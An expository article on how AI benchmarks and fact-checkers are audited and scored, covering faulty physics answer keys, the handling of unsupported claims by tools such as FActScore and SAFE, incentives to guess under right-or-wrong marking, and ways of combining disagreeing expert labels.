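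The reviewers put each case into one of three categories. A *model error* is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct key. A *grader error* is a correct answer that the grader rejected. On PHYBench, for example, a program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same value written as √6·P/18. A *benchmark error* is a fault in the question or the key. One PRISM-Physics question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector and listed three possible times, but gave no distance or speed. The model replied that the time couldn't be determined from the information given, and the grader marked it wrong.

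Across all six benchmarks, the reviewers counted 194 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 19 model errors, so the model was at fault in only 6 per cent of cases. These totals combine two kinds of count. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the reviewers recorded every faulty question they found, whether or not the model had failed it, and they could not count grader errors because they had no verdicts on individual answers. On the other four benchmarks, where every case began with a rejected answer, they counted 143 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 12 model errors.

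Ansari and colleagues then removed or repaired the faulty questions and tested the models again. Scores rose steeply on the three benchmarks that specialists had written:

| | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% |

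The faults had also masked differences between models. On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 15 points before the audit and by 33 points after it.

One of the repaired CritPt questions concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes a magnet as a grid of hexagons with a quantum spin at each corner. The question set the strength of every interaction between neighbouring spins to 1 and asked, among other things, for the lowest possible energy to three decimal places, but it didn't give the formula for the energy. Some physicists write each interaction as a product of two Pauli matrices, the standard matrices for describing a spin. Others use two spin operators, each of which is half a Pauli matrix, so their product is a quarter as large. Two physicists who both calculate perfectly can therefore report energies that differ by a factor of four, and at least one of those energies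 won't match a key with a single number. The reviewer added the formula with Pauli matrices to the question, which left the calculation as hard as before but with only one correct result.

### Auditing only the rejected answers

On four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They examined 250 rejected questions and none of the 252 accepted ones. This is a form of verification bias, because any wrong answer that the grader had accepted still counted as correct.

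Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and an all-knowing marker sorts them:

| | Actually right | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marked right (70) | 67 | 3 |
| Grader marked wrong (30) | 13 | 17 |

The original score is 70 per cent. Reviewers who recheck only the 30 rejected answers find that 13 are correct and report 83 per cent. But 3 of the 70 accepted answers are wrong, so the true figure is 67 + 13, or 80 per cent. Here the one-sided audit comes closer to the truth than the original score did, but its result is 3 points too high, and the error would be larger if the grader had accepted more wrong answers.

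Graders do accept wrong answers, as they did when two models repeated the dragon-dance paper's mistake. Another example comes from a tax test in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. Correcting the answer key raised the scores of all three models tested, but one answer from a Claude Haiku model was no longer marked correct. It had matched the old key only because its calculations contained steps that cancelled out.

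Repeated attempts also affected which cases reached the reviewers. On PHYBench and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model had up to five attempts at each question and stopped once the grader accepted an answer. A model that answers a sound question correctly half the time will fail all five attempts only about 3 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent. If the key is wrong, however, the grader rejects a correct answer every time. Most of the model's occasional mistakes therefore never reached the reviewers, while nearly all the faulty questions did. The tiny share of model errors reflects only questions the model failed on every attempt, so it is a poor measure of how often a single answer is wrong.

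The rise on Humanity's Last Exam needs particular care because Ansari and colleagues discarded its 86 faulty questions instead of repairing them. A score of 47.3 per cent on 202 questions amounts to about 95.5 correct answers. If none of those came from the discarded questions, they would make 82 per cent of the remaining 116, so removing the questions is enough to explain the whole rise to 78.7 per cent. Discarding them was right if the 86 really were faulty, but it doesn't show how the model would have done on sound versions.

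CMT-Benchmark provides better evidence. The reviewers examined all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one. The same grader marked the answers before and after these changes, so neither selective checking nor a change of grader can explain the 26-point rise in the model's score.

A faulty question doesn't always have a wrong key. GPT-5.6-Sol matched the original key on 61 per cent of the questions, although the reviewers considered only 40 per cent of them sound. It must often have guessed what an incomplete question meant. Rewording a question can also change what it tests. In a multiple-choice question about a quantum magnet, the key listed statements a and c, and the model chose a and b. The reviewer judged c false as written, reworded it to make it true, and changed the key to a, b and c. The model then chose all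 three.

The official key for CritPt isn't public, so the reviewers worked out their own answers to 56 of the 70 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 per cent against these answers with the original wording, and rewording questions added about 5 points. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had earlier given it a score of 32.3 per cent, or about 23 of the 70 questions. Even if all 23 were among the reviewers' 56, its score on those 56 would be only about 40 per cent.

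Most of the increase therefore came from changing the key, grader and test set-up, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without the official key. Ansari and colleagues blame the evaluation procedure. They also cite a separate audit by Anthropic, which obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions and reported a score of 88.4 per cent for its own model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic has an interest in a high score, but its reviewers reached a similar conclusion with a different set of corrections.

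### When the question's author was wrong

GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 on TheoPhysEval, a set of unpublished physics problems, partly because the answer key was corrected. Chandra and colleagues consulted the problems' authors about answers that disagreed with the key. Whenever the authors corrected a solution, the new one agreed with Astra's. The runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 46.

A specialist who concedes a mistake in a problem from their own research is credible. But disagreement prompted the second look, and Chandra and colleagues describe no similar re-examination of the answers that matched from the start. Two different mistakes are unlikely to produce the same string of digits, but the answers can match and still be wrong if the model and the key share a mistake. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Two problems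 also left a convention open, and the final key accepts each convention that the models used.

Humanity's Last Exam has had more scrutiny than most tests. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI for science, checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions through human review and AI-assisted literature searches. FutureHouse judged about 29 per cent of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

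In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's creators (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) put expert disagreement lower, at 15.4 per cent overall and about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rises to 25 per cent if one dissenting reviewer is enough to fault a question. Part of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how much disagreement each required. Phan and colleagues argue for using several reviewers and letting the question's author respond.

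The exam filtered out questions that leading models could already answer, which probably made its answer key less accurate, because a question with a wrong key looks like one that models cannot answer. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80 per cent of the rest. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. If no model matches a wrong key, all 50 faulty questions remain, and the share of wrong keys rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent. Any test that selects questions models fail will have this problem unless someone rechecks the remaining questions.

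Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. For each revision, two teams of specialists separately proposed a correction, and other specialists chose between the proposals or combined them. Models also attempted the questions, but Zhai and colleagues did not accept agreement among models as proof that an answer was correct.

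Scores on the text-only questions rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model. On questions where the wording or the key had changed, they rose by 30 to 40 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 10 points on the text-only questions and 38 on the changed ones, which implies that the changed questions made up about 26 per cent of the total. That is much less than one might expect from 1,143 revisions, because many of them corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a score.

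Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they tested a Qwen model along with its competitors. The Qwen model gained 8.2 points, one of the smaller gains, so the revisions don't seem to have favoured it.

Their results also suggest an easy way to find suspect questions. The models' stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points after faulty wording was fixed, so when a usually confident model states low confidence on a question, the question may be missing something. If the wording is clear but the key is wrong, the model would instead give a confident answer that the grader rejects. An auditor therefore has reason to check both kinds of question.

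### Deciding who is right

When a model and an answer key disagree, the model's general accuracy indicates only how likely it is to be right. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a key is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, then the model alone is right on 9.5 per cent of questions, the key alone is right on 4.5 per cent, and both are wrong on 0.5 per cent. The model is therefore right in about two thirds of the disagreements. A model that is right only 60 per cent of the time would be right in about 13 per cent of its disagreements with the same key. An evaluator who sides with a model because it is known to be strong is assuming the accuracy that the test is meant to measure.

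Some disputes can be checked without trusting either side. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for one pair of stars to the same quantity for another pair. The key's answer was −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither quantity can be negative, and neither can their ratio. The model had answered 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and the reviewer found that the key's author had done the algebra correctly but made a mistake in the last line. The speed limit settled the dragon-dance dispute in the same way. Showing that the key is wrong doesn't show that the model is right, so someone still has to work out the answer.

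Most disputes have no such shortcut and depend on a specialist's judgement, which the model's answer can influence. Following a fluent derivation is easier than finding its errors, and a reviewer who has just read one may repeat its mistake. On the four benchmarks where Ansari and colleagues examined only rejected answers, the reviewers were physics doctoral students who saw both the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review.

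Two students reviewed 196 of those questions and disagreed on 56. In 22 of those 56, one student blamed the model and the other blamed the key, the question or the grader. The final count had only 12 model errors, so a different tie-breaker could have changed it substantially. Reviewers of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark had to outline their own approach before they read a reference solution, which is a better safeguard. However, each question had only one reviewer, who was allowed to use AI tools.

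A fairer audit would start with a mixture of accepted and rejected answers and not tell the reviewers which were which. Two specialists would solve each question separately from its wording alone, without help from a model. If the wording allowed more than one answer, they would have to say so before they could know which reading favoured the model. They would then see the key and the model's answer, unlabelled and in random order. The question's author would have a chance to respond. The evaluator would apply every correction to all the models tested, including corrections that lowered a score.

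Parts of this procedure are already in use. Before releasing *PHYRD*, a test built from recent physics papers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had solvers attempt the problems blind, to check whether the question, solution and marking rules agreed.

Blind solving can work even if the model is better than every reviewer. Suppose two specialists are each right 90 per cent of the time, the model is right 95 per cent of the time, and the specialists' mistakes are independent. Both specialists are right on 81 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent. If they give the same wrong answer in a fifth of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer only 0.2 per cent of the time. When they agree, they are right more than 99 per cent of the time, so they can correct a model that is more accurate than either of them. Specialists who trained on the same textbooks would share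 more mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence.

The cost is high because every question needs two full solutions, and the 19 per cent or so on which the specialists disagree need a third. Checking only a small sample of the accepted answers would save money but can easily miss the errors. In the example of 100 answers, a random sample of 20 of the 70 accepted ones would have more than a one-in-three chance of including none of the three mistakes.

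Some questions will still be in dispute, as 689 were for Zhai and colleagues. Discarding them would bring back selection bias, so the evaluator should keep them and report lower and upper bounds on accuracy. If 5 questions in 100 are disputed, the bounds would be 5 percentage points apart.

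## Checking obscure facts against the written record

When a model writes a page about a village or a minor official, there is usually no answer key, so an evaluator has to compare the page with existing writing on the subject. Since 2023, researchers have built programs that automate this comparison. They work best on subjects with a long encyclopedia article. On obscure subjects they often find no evidence, and the score then depends heavily on how the evaluator counts unsupported claims.

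### From an answer to a score

Suppose the health authority asks a model for a short history of the village at the head of the valley. In one sentence, the model writes that the pit opened in 1868, closed in 1931 and was the pride of the village.

An automatic fact-checker first splits the sentence into three claims, one for each date and one about pride. It then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, replacing "the pit" with the name of the colliery. Next it selects the claims worth checking, and probably discards the one about pride as an opinion. It searches for evidence on the two dates and labels each claim as supported, refuted or without evidence. Finally, it combines the labels from the whole answer into a score.

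*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and found that whole sentences were too coarse to check as single units. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

Splitting can also change what a text means. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm both the title and the reputation without confirming that the title strengthened the reputation. Splitting can create trivial claims too. One system split a remark that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four claims, including "Longwood House is a place".

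These extra claims affect the score because the method gives every fact equal weight (*OpenFActScore*, 2025). The number of claims also depends on the splitter. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues ran two sets of splitting instructions on the same test texts. FActScore's instructions produced an average of about 23 claims per text, and VeriScore's produced about 8.

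Marking is harsher when the splitter keeps more detail in each claim. If a model gives the right population for France but the wrong year, a checker that treats the figure and the year as one claim gives no credit. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) marks the main statement and each qualification separately, so the model gets credit for the part it got right.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

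Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers to check each fact against Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, excluding answers in which the model declined to write a biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3 per cent, but the total included facts that the freelancers considered irrelevant. Without them, it would have scored about 64.5 per cent.

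Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which could reject a true fact because it checked the wrong page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named the director of one of his films. FActScore marked the fact as unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't name the director, although the film's own page would have confirmed it.

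Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) replaced the single Wikipedia page with Google Search and ran up to five searches for each claim. It added a step that makes claims self-contained and another that discards irrelevant ones. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took about 28 minutes and cost about 49 cents per answer when the steps ran one after another.

VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that someone could plausibly verify. A claim has to describe a single event or state, with enough detail about time and place to identify it, so the program skips advice, opinion and fiction. In 93 per cent of comparisons, human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's.

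### Three ways to count a claim without evidence

Suppose the village history contains 40 claims. The search supports 24, refutes 4 and finds nothing about the other 12.

| Treatment of the 12 claims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 24 ÷ 28 | 86% |
| Count them as false | 24 ÷ 40 | 60% |
| Leave them open | 24 ÷ 40 to 36 ÷ 40 | 60% to 90% |

The third row applies the worst-case bounds used earlier for unchecked claims.

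The choice makes an even larger difference on real data. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 model-written claims with the search results for each. They judged 176 claims supported and 9 contradicted, and could not decide on the other 135. The claims score 95 per cent if the undecided ones are left out and 55 per cent if they count as false.

Scoring only the claims that have evidence for or against them rewards a model for making claims that can't be checked. If the model replaced its four refuted claims about the village with four that no source mentions, its score would rise from 86 to 100 per cent, although the reader would be no better informed.

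Counting these claims as false removes that reward but penalises obscure truths. A correct statement from a parish newsletter that isn't online lowers the score as much as an invented date does. The model could raise its score from 60 to 86 per cent by deleting all 12 claims, even if all were true, and raise it further by adding facts that every encyclopedia contains.

Leaving the claims open favours neither kind of output, but the ranges for two models often overlap too much to rank them, as they did for models A and B.

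FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all count a claim against the model if the search doesn't support it. VeriScore began with separate labels for contradicted and inconclusive claims, but merged them because contradictions were so rare. Its extractor also skips statements it classifies as unverifiable. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar filter, whose instructions exclude a claim about "the war" if it doesn't specify which war. These filters can therefore remove a vague claim before the search, while a precise but obscure one stays in and counts as an error if the search finds no support.

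SAFE and VeriScore also try to stop models from raising their scores by writing very little. They combine precision, the share of claims that the search supports, with recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 100 per cent. VeriScore sets K at the median number of claims in all the models' answers. The combined score is

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

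If K is 30, the village history has a precision of 60 per cent, a recall of 80 per cent and a combined score of 69 per cent. Adding six well-known facts would raise the score to 79 per cent, and deleting the 12 obscure claims instead would raise it to 83 per cent. The recall term discourages very short answers, but it doesn't discourage leaving out obscure claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 checking the claims.

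### What later systems changed

Most later systems were designed to make checking faster or more accurate. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the damage from splitting sentences by checking simple ones whole. For a complicated sentence, it checks the links between the people, places and things the sentence mentions. If it can't resolve some of those links, it rewrites them as fuller claims and searches again for evidence.

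In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to manage the whole process. It groups claims about the same subject, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds. In their tests it made about 3 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE and 19 for VeriScore. On a test with human labels, EAVer accepted 36 per cent of the unsupported claims, while SAFE accepted 66 per cent and VeriScore 50 per cent. A "supported" label can therefore be wrong even when the program has searched.

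BAFE, ElementCheck and EAVer count claims without evidence as unsupported when scoring. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) instead reports the supported, refuted and undecided shares separately, so a reader can calculate the score under any of the three rules.

| System | Where it looks | What it does with claims without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | Counts them against the model |
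| SAFE | Google Search | Counts them against the model |
| VeriScore | Google Search | Skips those that look unverifiable, counts the rest against the model |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then Google Search | Counts them against the model |
| ElementCheck | Google Search, twice if needed | Counts them against the model |
| EAVer | Web search, when unsure | Counts them against the model |
| LLMpedia | Wikipedia and 133 approved websites | Reports them separately |

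### Rare subjects

Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80 per cent for the best-known people to 16 per cent for the most obscure. FActScore counts claims without supporting evidence as errors, so the drop could mean that ChatGPT made more mistakes about obscure people, that Wikipedia had less information about them, or both.

Saeed and Razniewski's newer measurements separate the two. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. It started with the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects linked in each new article. Subjects further from the start tended to be more obscure. A second model extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with Wikipedia.

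| Links from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Supported | Refuted | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The last three columns cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article. For the 433 sampled subjects without one, the researchers searched approved websites and found usable pages for 311. Those pages supported 57.6 per cent of the claims, refuted 0.6 per cent and left 41.8 per cent undecided.

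Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the problem is coverage, not hallucination. They point out that the share of refuted claims stays below 2 per cent at every distance. But a low refuted share is weak evidence that the undecided claims are true, because reference works rarely record what did not happen. If a model invents a minor award for a forgotten engineer, no article will mention that he never won it, and the invention will count as "no evidence".

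Min and colleagues examined 30 facts marked as unsupported in biographies written by Perplexity, a search-based system. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another 7 counted as errors mainly because Wikipedia would probably have mentioned them if they were true. That inference is reasonable for a film star's leading roles, but much less so for a village whose article is four sentences long. The annotators had mislabeled 3 more, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page.

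The model that checked the LLMpedia claims also made mistakes. A human reviewer rechecked 99 claims, 33 each that the model had judged supported, refuted and undecided, and found 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 undecided. The true share of refuted claims may therefore be smaller than reported. For subjects six links away, the evidence is consistent with an accuracy anywhere between 56 and 99 per cent.

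The facts in a single answer can also become more obscure as it gets longer. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 90.5 per cent at 500. Precision dropped more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several, which suggests that it was running out of facts it could state reliably. But BAFE counts a claim as an error when its searches find no support, so part of the drop may come from scarcer evidence about minor details.

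### How SAFE "beat" human annotators

DeepMind described SAFE's performance as superhuman. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE and human annotators agreed on 72 per cent of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76.

SAFE and the annotators disagreed on roughly 4,500 facts, and the claim of superiority rests on a random sample of 100, or about 2 per cent of them. The sample's margin of error is eight or nine points, which is small enough to show that SAFE was right in most disputes. The sample doesn't show how often SAFE was right overall, because it left out every fact on which SAFE and the annotators agreed. SAFE's accuracy would be about 93 per cent if all of those shared verdicts were correct, and lower if any were wrong.

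The comparison also favoured SAFE. The human labels came from the FActScore biographies, and Zhao and colleagues note that those annotators could use only preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the web. An annotator who correctly reported that a page didn't mention a fact could be counted wrong if SAFE found the fact elsewhere. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might mean only better than an underpaid crowd worker. VentureBeat agreed that a fair test would need expert fact-checkers.

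Zhao and colleagues later had three people with full internet access label 786 facts from the same kind of biography. SAFE matched the majority verdict 84.5 per cent of the time, FActScore 70 per cent and their own BAFE 89.3 per cent.

SAFE did much worse on specialist research reports. Huang and colleagues tested it and VeriScore on 621 labelled claims from their DeepFact collection, counting each claim as either supported or unsupported. SAFE was right on 55.9 per cent and VeriScore on 52.5 per cent. By their counts, about 59 per cent were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored higher than both.

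SAFE recognised only 41 per cent of the supported claims. The evidence for a specialist claim is often spread over a whole paper, so a search that returns short extracts may miss it. Checkers like SAFE often default to "unsupported" when the search fails. Huang and colleagues built a checker that reads documents in more depth and asks follow-up questions. It reached 83.4 per cent using the same model, GPT-4.1, and cost $1.16 per claim.

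### Letting a model challenge the experts

Those results depend on the accuracy of DeepFact's labels, and experts working alone had missed many of the planted errors. Huang and colleagues at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University therefore treated the experts' labels as open to revision.

In their procedure, Audit-then-Score, a model checks the same claims as the experts. When it disagrees with a claim's current label, it must submit its own verdict with evidence and reasons. An expert compares this with the reasons for the current label and changes the label only if the model's case is stronger. The researchers then score the model against the updated labels. They ran three rounds, each with a stronger model than the last, and measured progress on the 143 hidden claims whose answers they already knew.

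The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 per cent to 80.4 per cent after the first round, 85.3 per cent after the second and 90.9 per cent after the third. They examined fewer claims as disputes were settled, from all 621 at the start to 182 in the last round. Their first pass took about two thirds of the total time.

Huang and colleagues also recorded how the experts responded to the model:

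| Expert at first | Model | Expert after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

When the experts were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 19 of 23 cases, so they weren't simply copying the model. But in the 16 cases where both were wrong, no expert found the right answer. A claim is rechecked only if the model's answer contradicts its label, so an error that the model and the expert share can go uncorrected through every round.

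Part of the improvement may also come from the choice of hidden claims. There were 143 claims, and 120 of them contained a planted error, so an expert who rejected every claim would score 84 per cent. If reading the model's objections made the experts more suspicious, their accuracy on these claims would rise even if they were no better at telling true from false. The published accuracy figures combine the true and false claims, so they can't rule this out.

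The labels may also drift towards the model's view. An expert who reads many persuasive cases from the model may begin to adopt its tendencies, such as relying on the sources it finds most easily. A model with the same tendencies would then score well whether or not it was right. Huang and colleagues' own checker proposed changes to the labels in the second and third rounds, and later came first on the finished test. It may be the best checker, but it had also helped shape the labels it was scored against.

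Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They keep dated versions of the labels, use the hidden claims for regular checks, and plan a new expert review whenever changes affect more than 5 per cent of the verdicts. The hidden claims are the strongest of these safeguards because their answers don't depend on anyone's later opinion. They will become more important because the researchers intend to let models decide most future disputes.

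The procedure also can't settle a claim that the scientific literature doesn't address. Huang and colleagues point out that their checkers compare claims with existing papers and cannot run new experiments.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know an obscure fact. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing, however unsure it is.

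Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with made-up details. Developers who train or select models on such scores will tend to get models that guess. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing is still the better strategy when the search finds nothing.

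"Why Language Models Hallucinate" offers a theory of why obscure facts are a particular problem. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Under the theory's assumptions, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but right-or-wrong tests penalise it for declining.

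Kalai and colleagues propose stating a required level of confidence, t, in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than t, the required confidence. A mistake loses 1 point when t is 50 per cent and 9 points when t is 90 per cent. The proposal is for established tests to adopt this rule, because developers who compete on ordinary accuracy have little reason to care about a separate test for hallucination.

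The testing firm Artificial Analysis penalizes wrong answers in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's main index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The firm also reports a model's hallucination rate, which is the share of questions it answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly.

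Recalling more facts and guessing less are separate abilities. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at launch that GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly but guessed on 81 per cent of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 per cent correctly but guessed on 26 per cent of the rest. Haiku therefore scored slightly higher on the index, at about −6 to GPT-5's −10 or so, despite answering far fewer questions correctly.

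Leading models' guessing rates still differed widely in late 2026. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The following month, it reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The Claude and OpenAI models ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, so the settings may explain some of the gap.

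A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In a 2026 snapshot, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 per cent, and an index of 43. It must therefore have answered about 24 per cent of the questions incorrectly, or nearly three quarters of those it didn't get right. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, a model that guesses often can still rank near the top of the table if it knows enough.

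AA-Omniscience measures guessing only on facts with known answers. According to Artificial Analysis, a model wrote the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, using a process meant to make them unambiguous. Declining to answer is therefore better than a mistake but never the best response. For the village's population in 1911, by contrast, the best response is to say that no record survives. A model could learn to decline difficult benchmark questions and still invent a figure for the village. An evaluator could test for this without knowing the population, by asking for it and marking any exact figure as unjustified. The evaluator would first have to confirm that the record was lost.

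## Questions on which experts disagree

Sometimes specialists have read plenty of evidence on a question and still disagree. The lung specialists, for example, disagree about whether to try drug A before drug B in moderate disease. If the model recommends trying drug A first, the health authority can't grade that recommendation until it knows why they disagree.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two specialists may disagree about which of two drugs is better because one carelessly misread a table and swapped the drugs. The question may be ambiguous, so that one specialist defines "moderate disease" by a breathing test and the other by the patient's symptoms. The evidence may be unsettled, or the specialists may weigh extra months of life against side effects differently because they have different values.

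| Source of disagreement | Is there a single right answer? | What would end the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Yes | A second look |
| Ambiguous question | One for each meaning of the question | Clearer wording |
| Unsettled evidence | Yes, but nobody knows it yet | A larger trial |
| Different values | No | Possibly nothing |

Test writers can often find out why experts disagree by showing them each other's reasons and asking them again. This should eliminate most careless errors, and rewording the question should remove any ambiguity. The test writers can then ask the experts who still disagree whether the result of a large trial would change their minds. Those who say yes disagree about the evidence, while the rest disagree about values. Many test writers skip this work and drop disputed questions, which causes selection bias.

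### Taking a majority vote

The usual way to turn several opinions into one answer is to take a majority vote. If three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right on 51.2 per cent of questions and exactly two are right on 38.4 per cent. The majority is therefore right on 89.6 per cent of questions.

The gain from voting disappears if the experts learned from the same teachers and make the same mistakes. Three experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time and always agree produce a majority that is also right only 80 per cent of the time. If they give identical answers on half the questions and answer independently on the other half, the majority is right 84.8 per cent of the time. Voting does harm on questions that most experts get wrong. Three independent experts who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a majority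 that is right only 35 per cent of the time. A plain vote can't identify a correct minority answer, but the "surprisingly popular" method tries to do so by also asking people to predict how others will answer.

Experts can also make the same errors because a case is hard. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* compares dermatologists' diagnoses with the labels on two sets of skin images. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The dermatologists' kappa with the labels was 0.61 on ordinary images but 0.08 on images that neural networks had misclassified. On images like these, a vote among dermatologists would be a poor way to catch the networks' mistakes.

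A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that a label backed by two experts out of three means something very different from a unanimous one, yet most evaluations treat them the same. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), three dermatologists gave the same main diagnosis in 267 of 428 cases of acne, but in only 2 of 49 cases of allergic contact dermatitis. At least two agreed in 27 of those 49 cases, so 25 of the 27 majority labels had a dissenter.

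### Estimating each expert's reliability

Voting gives careful and careless experts equal weight. An evaluator with an answer key could give the careful ones more weight, but without a key it is hard to know who is careful. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the experts' error rates and the unknown correct answers together. They developed the method for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient.

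The method starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer to each question. It compares each rater's answers with the provisional ones to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of mistake, and counts how common each answer is. It then uses those estimates to calculate the probability of each answer to each question. These probabilities replace the provisional answers, and the method repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

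Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the method overrules a majority. Applied to chest X-rays, their figures would mean that 20 per cent of patients have a disease and that three doctors have these reporting rates:

| | Reports disease when present | Reports disease when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 75% | 40% |
| Doctor 2 | 65% | 30% |
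| Doctor 3 | 90% | 20% |

Doctors 1 and 2 report disease on one X-ray, and doctor 3 doesn't. The method multiplies the frequency of each true state by the chance of each doctor's report:

Disease: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

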